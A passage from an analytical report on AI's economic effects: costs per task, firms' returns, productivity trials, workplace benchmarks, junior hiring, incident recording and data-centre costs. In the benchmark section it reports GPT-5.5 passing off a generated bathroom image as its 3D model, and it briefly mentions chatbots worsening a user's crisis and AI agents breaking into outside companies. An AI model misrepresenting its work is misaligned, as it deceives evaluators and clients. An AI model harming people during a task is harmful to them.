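|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | $2.00 | $3.00 |
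| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Token cost per completed task | $4.00 | $3.33 |
| Cost per completed task, with $10 of checking per attempt | $24.00 | $14.44 |

In this example, the token price falls by 50%, the cost of an attempt rises by 50%, and the full cost of a completed task falls by 40%. Each of these figures could accurately be reported as a change in "the price of AI". If the two models had the same success rate, the newer one would have cost more for the same work.

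Checking is the largest part of the last row, and there is some evidence that it matters in practice. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) describes a European Central Bank survey in which 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work. Among those who didn't report this, the most common explanation was the extra time they spent on review.

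A falling price per task doesn't guarantee a smaller bill either. If the firm in the example gives the newer model three times as many tasks, its token bill rises 2.5-fold even though each task costs less. This may partly explain why 38% of organisations in a Gartner survey reported by TechRadar were over their AI budgets. A firm can tell cheaper work from wasted money only if it records which attempts succeeded, which takes far more effort than reading the total off an invoice.

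### What it returns

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax, whether a gain or a loss, stayed at 37%. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, which may have grown at firms that already saw one in 2025.

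The share of firms that succeed with AI depends heavily on the definition of success. People Matters cites a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, and De Lima, Johnston and Malin, in *AI impact on employment 2026*, report how firms rated their AI initiatives. Together with the surveys already mentioned, they give answers from 3% to 93%:

| Definition of success | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation hit its targets for productivity, efficiency and costs | 3% | Gartner, via TechRadar |
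| AI brought both higher revenue and lower costs | 12% | PwC, via People Matters |
| AI had some effect on earnings | 37% | McKinsey |
| An initiative from the past year is on track for a positive return within 12 months | 46% of initiatives | De Lima and colleagues |
| AI had a positive impact on the business | 93% of AI users | Goldman Sachs, via The Tribune |

The samples differ, but the order is roughly as expected, with the strictest definition at the top and the vaguest at the bottom. All of these are managers' own judgements rather than figures from audited accounts.

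In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. (Press reports differ because the abstract of the first version gave "over 80%" for employment or productivity.) Counting small effects as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, the researchers estimated an average gain of 0.29% over three years. To answer, executives had to imagine what sales would have been without AI. Few people could detect a gain of half a percent that way, so "no impact" probably includes many effects too small to notice.

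Workers report larger gains than executives do. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among workers, 9% said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and another 24% said between one and eight. Even if these workers saved only the minimum for their group, the average across all workers would be 0.96 hours a week, or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week. That is roughly eight times the productivity gain that executives had reported the previous winter.

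Some of that gap may be exaggeration. In another survey that People Matters cites, 19% of executives said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with 2% of non-managers. Yet only 7% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for more than five hours a week. Savings that large are suspicious, even though the surveys covered different executives and a short instruction can replace a long job. Controlled studies avoid this problem by measuring output directly, but they have others.

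### What buyers pay

Revenue at the companies that sell AI gives a very different impression from the surveys of returns. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, after a mid-August report of over $40 billion.

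Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited. An annualised figure is typically recent revenue, such as one month's, projected over a year. A company that earns $5 billion in its best month can therefore report annualised revenue of $60 billion, even if it earned half as much in each earlier month. OpenAI's apparent jump of up to 75% in under seven weeks is so large that it may reflect differences between the two reports in definitions or in the age of the data.

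Revenue shows what buyers are willing to pay, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but it doesn't show what they get in return. It also includes payments from consumers, who have no business earnings for AI to improve. There are three possible explanations for why payments are rising while returns remain scarce.

The first reading is that firms are still investing. The OECD estimates, according to Nairametrics, that AI adoption so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. It cautions that these gains haven't fully appeared in economic data because firms need time to reorganise their work. Many firms seem prepared to wait. WICPA's *Survey* (2026), a summary from an accountants' association, reports that only 6% of 2,360 executives surveyed internationally would cut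 AI investment if current projects didn't pay off in 2026. This supports the reading only weakly, because firms would also be willing to wait if their investments were going to disappoint them.

The second explanation is that the benefits are real but unmeasured. An hour saved raises sales per employee only if the worker uses it to make something that customers buy. In the European Central Bank survey, 47% of workplace users said AI improved the quality of their work, but better quality may not affect sales for years. Other workers may go home earlier. Among UK directors and senior managers, 43% said AI had shortened their working day, though that figure comes from monday.com, a software vendor.

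The third is overspending. Gartner reports a 3% success rate, yet 85% of organisations plan to spend more in 2027. In monday.com's survey, 57% of business leaders said watching competitors increased the pressure to adopt AI. A firm that buys AI because its rivals have may keep paying for a long time without a return.

None of these readings fits every firm, probably because firms spend very different amounts on AI. More than half of US firms expect to spend at most $200 per employee on it this year. If an hour of an employee's time costs $40, AI has to save each employee at most five hours a year to cover that, which would be too little to show up in the accounts. These firms can report "no effect" even if they have wasted little and are not about to see a breakthrough. They give most of the answers in a survey that counts each firm once, but provide only a small part of the money that AI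 companies receive.

Revenue can therefore grow rapidly even while most firms see no return. This doesn't show whether the heaviest spenders are getting their money's worth. To find out, a survey would have to report returns separately for each level of spending. If firms that spend $3,000 per employee saw no more benefit than those that spend $200, overspending would become the most convincing of the three explanations.

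## Why do test scores and results at work differ?

Researchers who record output directly, instead of asking managers to estimate it, have mostly found clear gains on single tasks but much smaller gains in finished products. In software, the field with the most data, there is no sign yet that people use more of what developers release.

### Single tasks

The simplest experiments time people on a short, self-contained task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as the user types, in which programmers had to write a small web server as quickly as possible. He, Agarwal and colleagues note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) that controlled experiments on isolated tasks have found speed-ups of 21–56%.

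Customer support is closer to ordinary work, because the questions come from real customers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its support agents a GPT-based assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Access raised issues resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the study covered 5,179 agents and that the most skilled and experienced gained little. A likely reason, mentioned in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), is that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. An employer whose staff are mostly veterans should therefore expect a gain of less than 14%.

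A randomised trial with experienced programmers had the opposite result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers brought 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them.

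METR, which ran that trial, started a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). This time, tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 16 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial finds no saving. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. The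 true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one, but METR's data can't show by how much.

### From code to software that people use

A resolved issue in customer support is nearly the finished product, but software code has to pass through several more stages before anyone can use it. Two large studies have followed code through some of those stages.

A study by He and colleagues uses the records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026, two months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but they don't show which model anyone used.

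Among developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests a month rose 109%, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Estimates from other methods range from 14% to 72%, partly because some average over the whole period while others describe usage in April 2026. One of the low estimates isn't statistically significant.

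The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced most of the lost human review. Reversals of earlier changes, a rough sign of bad code, didn't become more common, although this measure would miss defects that take a year to surface. Spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company had put no limit on AI use, so He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

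In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that work alone.

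| Output | Level after adoption, relative to without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

AI raised these developers' output by 1,630%, 180% or 30%, depending on how output is measured, and only the 30% figure describes software that is ready for users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies build for themselves.

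The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier that looked for AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits. It attributed 29% of Python functions in the US to AI, but the estimated gain in code contributions was 3.6%.

### Two tests built from paid work

Exam questions differ from jobs, so some test designers have built benchmarks from paid work. Two of these give very different results. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The scoring rules look similar, since both scores are the share of tasks on which the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

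*GDPval* and *Remote Labor Index* use very different tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, with tasks built from the work of people who had 14 years' experience on average. The occupations include compliance officers, social workers and news editors, whose work often ends in a document. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had completed. The 240 projects came from the freelance platform Upwork and include 3D models, animations, architectural plans and audio (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

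Such projects can fail in many ways because the agent has to operate specialised software and deliver several files that agree with each other. In a review of failed projects, 45.6% were of amateurish quality and 35.7% were incomplete. In some, the design of a house changed from one view to the next. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

Scores also depend on how the work is graded. GDPval's graders compare two pieces of work and choose the one they prefer or call a tie. On the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators inspect the files and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how much careful inspection can change a score. The centre built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human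 evaluators about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model but came from an image generator. Evaluators had to open the 3D file to see that the actual model was crude and untextured.

An error of that size would still leave most of the gap between 6.3% and 84.9%, so task selection is probably the main cause. Someone could check this by grading GDPval's tasks under the client-acceptance rule.

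Newer scores are higher but hard to compare with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5 has the best published result on the Remote Labor Index, at 15.8%. That is about 38 projects, up from six when the test launched in late 2025. Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. The first agents could spend $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150, and newer agents also revise their work after a second agent criticises it.

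On GDPval, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full at 1857. Under the usual Elo formula, a nine-point lead means that the first model should win about 51% of direct comparisons with the second, but it doesn't measure how often either would beat a professional.

Scores on a third test of long professional tasks, Agents' Last Exam, fall between those on the other two. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 38.2% for Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra. An employer could find a score to support almost any view of whether AI is ready, so it would be more useful to ask which test resembles the job.

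### Research without an answer key

The Remote Labor Index can compare an AI's work with a finished example, but no such example exists for a research question until someone has answered it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked each paper's authors to grade the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power.

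The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. Still, the agents failed to work out what to try and whether the result answered the question, a part of research that coding benchmarks hardly test.

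### Where the gains go

A test task usually comes with everything needed to solve it and a way to check the answer, so someone has already done part of the job. At work, much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects far better than any model could from reading the files. He et al. found something similar in their company's code, where AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

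Work also needs checking. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the useful output of an agent at any stage is

min(a, φh)

where a is the amount the AI produces, h is the time people spend on review, and φ is how much they can review per hour. If an agent writes 40 pull requests a day and a reviewer can properly check one an hour for eight hours, only eight are usable. Doubling the agent's speed changes nothing. The company in He and colleagues' study escaped this limit by handing review to software and checking less carefully, which works as long as the unchecked code is good.

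A firm can check less of a model's work if it can predict where the model will fail, but an average success rate doesn't show whether failures are predictable. For example, two models could both score 90% on a benchmark of invoice processing. If one fails only on handwritten invoices, a clerk can process those and leave the rest to the model. If the other fails at random, the clerk has to check every invoice, so the model saves little work.

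The rest of the work also limits the gain, as it does for Anthropic's research. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the remainder takes as long as before, total output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As an illustration, suppose coding is 30% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast. The denominator is 0.7 + 0.3/2.8, or 0.807, so output rises by about 24%. The 2.8 is Demirer and colleagues' figure for commits, but the 30% is an assumption, and the result's closeness to the 30% rise in releases proves nothing. The table shows how much depends on it:

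| Speed of coding | Coding is 30% of the work | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as fast | +24% | +47% | +106% |
| 10 times as fast | +37% | +82% | +257% |
| Instant | +43% | +100% | +400% |

In the first column, going from 2.8 times as fast to instant adds only 19 percentage points. A coding model could therefore set records on every programming benchmark yet hardly affect how often a team releases software.

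The formula may overstate the gain, because faster coding can slow the other steps. If review was 20% of the work and now takes 50% longer, since there is more code to read, the gain falls from 24% to about 10%.

The formula also assumes that people spend the time they save on the remaining steps. Demirer and colleagues work out what happens if they don't, and human effort at the next stage stays fixed. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the work that comes after it. Even with unlimited code, the next stage's output can then grow only by a factor of

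(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity and θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the one before. If σ is 0.25 and θ is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the limit is 1.26.

### Slow reorganisation

Firms can widen a bottleneck by hiring reviewers, changing who approves what, or redesigning the product so that mistakes matter less. These changes take time and money before they bring any benefit. A firm that moves five of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its processes will probably serve fewer customers at first. Official statistics count the lost sales but not the half-finished redesign, so measured productivity dips before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

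He and colleagues describe a precedent in the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only when accompanied by new skills and reorganised work. Their own results fit the rising part of the curve. Output was 1.51 times its level before adoption after three months with AI, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. They found no dip, though pull requests wouldn't show one if the extra work fell on reviewers or managers.

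Supporters of the J-curve can explain almost any disappointing result as the bottom of the J. To make their claim falsifiable, they would have to say when the rise should begin and how large it should be.

### Would newer models change the results?

Workplace studies take so long that they usually describe old models. If a study takes 18 months from first data to publication, the best models gain about 21 ECI points in that time at the current rate, which is roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This delay matters more for some studies than for others.

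METR's first trial is no longer a good guide to whether AI slows experienced developers down. The developers used models from early 2025, and METR now thinks AI probably speeds them up. The trial is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speed, since that error concerns people rather than models. The customer-support result is even older. A newer assistant might produce a larger gain, or it might answer so many customers by itself that issues resolved per human hour would no longer measure the benefit.

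Low scores on the Remote Labor Index have also become outdated quickly. In June 2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best score was below 5% and had barely moved. Soon afterwards, Fable 5 scored more than three times as high, and Scale Labs' table doesn't yet include Opus 5.5 or Astra. Kirgis and colleagues' result could become outdated just as fast. However, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in its November tests, which suggests that open-ended research is still difficult for newer models.

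The objection weakens the finding that gains shrink on the way to a finished product much less, because Demirer and colleagues compared several generations of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so releases grew a little more than a quarter as much. With agents added, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, or a sixth as much. Better tools led to more releases but widened the gap between code and releases. The increase in review at He and colleagues' company is also hard to blame on weak models, since it came from the amount of AI-written code. A model whose code needed less checking could reduce the review work, but one that only wrote code faster would add to it.

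It may be too early to judge whether people use the new software. Three months is a short time for an app to attract users, and agents that work alone only became common in 2025. If delay is the main reason for the gap, releases should start to catch up with commits among the developers who adopted agents first, and their apps should gain users after the first three months. Demirer and colleagues could check both predictions by following the same developers and apps through 2027.

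## What do affected people see, and who records it?

Few of the indicators discussed so far capture how people experience AI's effects on them. A graduate finds fewer openings, an applicant receives a rejection within minutes, a pensioner sends money to a voice that sounds like her grandson's, and a teenager discovers that classmates have made a fake nude image of her. Some people confide in a chatbot that makes a crisis worse. Households near a data centre may see their electricity bills rise. Others get help they couldn't otherwise have had. For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer uses a chatbot to understand an eviction notice.

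Hardly any of these people can record what happened in a form that enters the statistics. The applicant has only an email, which probably doesn't mention AI. Whether her case is counted depends on journalists, courts, regulators and researchers, who all notice different things.

### How a case enters the record

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article. Editors check that the report fits the definition, then add it to an existing incident or create a new one. The OECD's incident monitor instead uses software to scan news articles, pick out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and group articles about the same event.

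Both therefore depend heavily on the press. Suppose a finance worker transfers $20 million after a video call with a fake version of his boss, and 1,000 pensioners each lose $500 to cloned voices. The first case will probably make international news and be recorded as an incident. The pensioners' losses may be recorded as a single incident if a newspaper writes about the trend, or not at all if none does.

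People can complain to a regulator without press coverage, but they have to know that AI was involved and where to complain. To sue, they also need money or a lawyer willing to take the risk. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software claimed that it discriminated against older applicants, among others. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period. That figure doesn't show how many of them AI rejected, if any, but a tally of lawsuits would count the whole dispute as one case.

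None of these instruments records help. The tenant who understood her eviction notice in time has no database to report to.

### The missing denominator

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. A count like this is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

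The table shows how differently the same kind of rise can come about. The numbers are invented.

| | Uses | Harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Second year, if use doubles and becomes safer | 2 million | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Second year, if use becomes more dangerous | 1 million | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Second year, if only reporting doubles | 1 million | 200 | 100% | 200 |

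In the second row, incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, so the rate per use falls by 25%. In the third row, the rate rises by 50%, yet the database shows the same 150 incidents. The last row has the largest count, although nothing has changed for the victims. If AI use doubled between 2023 and 2024 and reporting habits stayed the same, the actual 56% rise in recorded incidents would mean that harms per use fell by 22%, but nobody knows how much reporting changed.

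A falling rate may not be reassuring, since 100 more people are harmed in the second row than in the first. A regulator needs the rate to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, and the total to decide how many caseworkers to hire. The right denominator for the rate depends on the harm. For hiring software, it is the number of applications screened. For fabricated images, the number of people who could become victims makes more sense, because a victim may never have used AI. Neither the rate nor the total reflects severity, since an insulting chatbot reply and a break-in by AI agents at an outside company can each count as one incident. Several such break-ins happened in 2026.

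Crime statistics have the same weakness, and governments deal with it by asking a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported. A similar survey would probably work well for AI scams and fabricated images, but it would work badly for automated decisions, because people can't report a program they didn't know about.

People who know something has gone wrong may be unable to identify the cause. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that many recent graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work. A graduate who sends 100 applications and hears nothing can't tell whether AI now does the work, screened out her application, or helped 500 rivals write better letters. Time savings are easier to observe, though people often misjudge those too. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, a third of American workers said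 AI saved them at least an hour a week.

### Young workers and the 19% gap

Employment has much better records than scams do, because employers have to keep track of whom they pay. Researchers with data on millions of workers still disagree about how much AI has contributed to the decline in junior hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive their 19% shortfall from two changes in the employment of 22–25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026. Employment fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three fifths. If it had also grown by 10% in the exposed occupations, it would have reached 110% of its starting level. It fell to 89%, which is 19% below that (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Exposure ratings apply to occupations, so they don't show whether a particular employer uses AI.

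Several details fit an AI explanation. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use the Claude chatbot to do tasks for them, and mostly absent where they use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Employment among the most exposed young workers also fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most.

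When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean that something other than AI hurt graduate jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at replacing knowledge from textbooks, it would affect graduate jobs most, and the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect.

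Exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed, they gained about 13 points in the pandemic, lost that gain by November 2022, and have since fallen to 17 points below their pre-pandemic position. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the fall before November 2022, but not the fall since.

The size of the gap may not apply to the whole country. The payroll sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees of firms that used ADP throughout the period, so it excludes start-ups founded since 2021 and overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a 2-point gap, with an interval that includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and most of the discrepancy comes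 from education, health and public administration. The payroll data are therefore good evidence about young office workers at established firms, but a poor basis for applying the 19% figure to all exposed jobs in America.

### Is it remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies like this may blame AI for an effect of working from home. Juniors need supervision and learn from the people around them. Both are harder at a distance, so remote work makes inexperienced staff less attractive to hire. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. When occupations are ranked by how well they suit remote work and by how much AI can help, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom.

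The study used 243 million records of new hires from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When AI exposure and remote-work exposure are analysed separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either one (roughly from well below average to well above it) predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are included in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later, which is stronger evidence than a rating of what people could do from home.

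The effects of AI and remote work can be separated only because AI-exposed jobs and remote jobs don't fully overlap. Bank tellers and receptionists have high AI exposure but can't easily work from home, whereas family therapists can work from home but have relatively low exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among jobs people can't do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, which is hard to attribute to remote work.

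They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could on payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Online résumés probably cover consultants better than receptionists, and data on receptionists is among the most useful for telling the two explanations apart. They also defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role.

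The two studies' main indicators also differ. Lambert and Schindler's result concerns the junior share of hires, while the 19% concerns the number of young people in work. The junior share can fall even when a firm hires just as many juniors. If a firm hires 40 juniors and 60 seniors one year, then 40 juniors and 80 seniors the next, the share falls from 40% to 33%.

The timing makes remote work a more plausible cause than AI for the start of the decline. The economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and very few US firms were using AI even in late 2023. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent decline than of its start, since the payroll gap kept growing until June 2026, when firms were using far more AI. Lambert and Schindler, whose data stop in 2025, don't rule out large effects of AI. Remote work could have started the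 decline and AI prolonged it.

If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should recover at firms that bring their staff back to the office, even if those firms use a lot of AI. Someone with payroll records and data on firms' office attendance and AI policies could check this.

### What unemployment figures miss

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put recent graduates' unemployment rate at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026. This rate can be consistent with a 19% gap, even though it may seem low by comparison.

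In the payroll sample, about 57% of 22–25-year-olds' jobs were in the exposed occupations in November 2022. Employment in those occupations then fell by 11%, which reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in other occupations added back about 4 points, so the total fell by only 2%. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts towards the gap but isn't unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* also reports a 42% underemployment rate for recent graduates, which covers those in jobs that don't usually require a degree.

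Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out people who have never had a job, even if they have applied for programming jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, assigns unemployed people to their last job. The study nevertheless found that unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates whose last jobs were in the more exposed occupations.

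| Source | Data | What it measures well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records from large US firms | Number of young people in each occupation | Start-ups, freelancers |
| Lambert and Schindler | Online résumés and job advertisements from four countries | Mix of junior and senior hires | Total number of jobs, workers without online profiles |
| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | US household survey | Unemployment after a previous job | First-time jobseekers by occupation |

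None of these sources contains a randomized experiment, so none can show by itself that AI caused a change. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young graduates with young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI. Unemployment has risen in both groups over three years, and the institute concludes that AI is unlikely to be the driver. This comparison would be more convincing if young people without degrees were not exposed at all, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find declining employment in highly exposed jobs that few graduates do. AI could therefore be affecting both groups, as could a general slowdown in hiring.

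Payroll data exclude freelancers, who experienced some of the earliest effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Remote work is unlikely to explain these changes, since online freelancers already worked remotely.

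### What developers disclose

Developers could measure some kinds of harm before their models reach anyone. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A topic scored 0 if it was missing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.

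Developers averaged a score of 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. (Release reports averaged 0.56 for companies and 0.77 for universities, so the overall 0.77 probably includes evaluations that developers published later.) The method partly explains the size of the gap. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies topic by topic, so a study of bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it omitted. The scores also measure how detailed an evaluation is, not whether its methods are sound. Still, an average below 1 means that developers usually mentioned a topic vaguely or not at all.

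Only 15 of the 186 reports (8%) mentioned the labour of data workers and moderators. Outsiders add little information about it, because they can't know whom a developer hired, for what tasks and at what pay.

Reuel and colleagues find that environmental reporting dropped significantly after the third quarter of 2023, but their quarterly average score had already fallen from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later. It recovered to 0.79 by the end of 2024 and was 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Some quarters include only a handful of models, and the averages depend on which companies released them. Meta averaged 2.75 on this topic, for instance, while Anthropic and Mistral averaged zero. But reporting also became less detailed within individual companies. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models and only vague mentions for its latest.

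To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are compulsory, and that their company played down bias because of the political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Offensive output gets much more attention because it can embarrass a company and is easier to define. A lack of good methods also hinders evaluation of privacy and moderation labour. It is less of an excuse for not reporting environmental impact, which several developers described in detail in 2022, although one interviewee noted that some providers of computing power won't reveal a data centre's postcode.

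Ten interviews can't show how common each motive is, but the answers are consistent with the scores. Better reports would still leave much of the problem unsolved, because all seven topics concern the model and its production. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, so a developer could score 3 on every topic without knowing whether an employer using its model had wrongly rejected anyone.

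### Next door to a data centre

The missing postcode also matters to neighbours, because a data centre's noise, water use, demands on the grid and tax payments are local. Neighbours can learn little about any of these from national electricity totals.

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so network costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 500 gigawatt-hours. If connecting it adds $20 million a year, network costs fall to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour because they are spread over more sales. If it adds $80 million, they rise to 12 cents, unless the regulator makes the data centre pay the difference.

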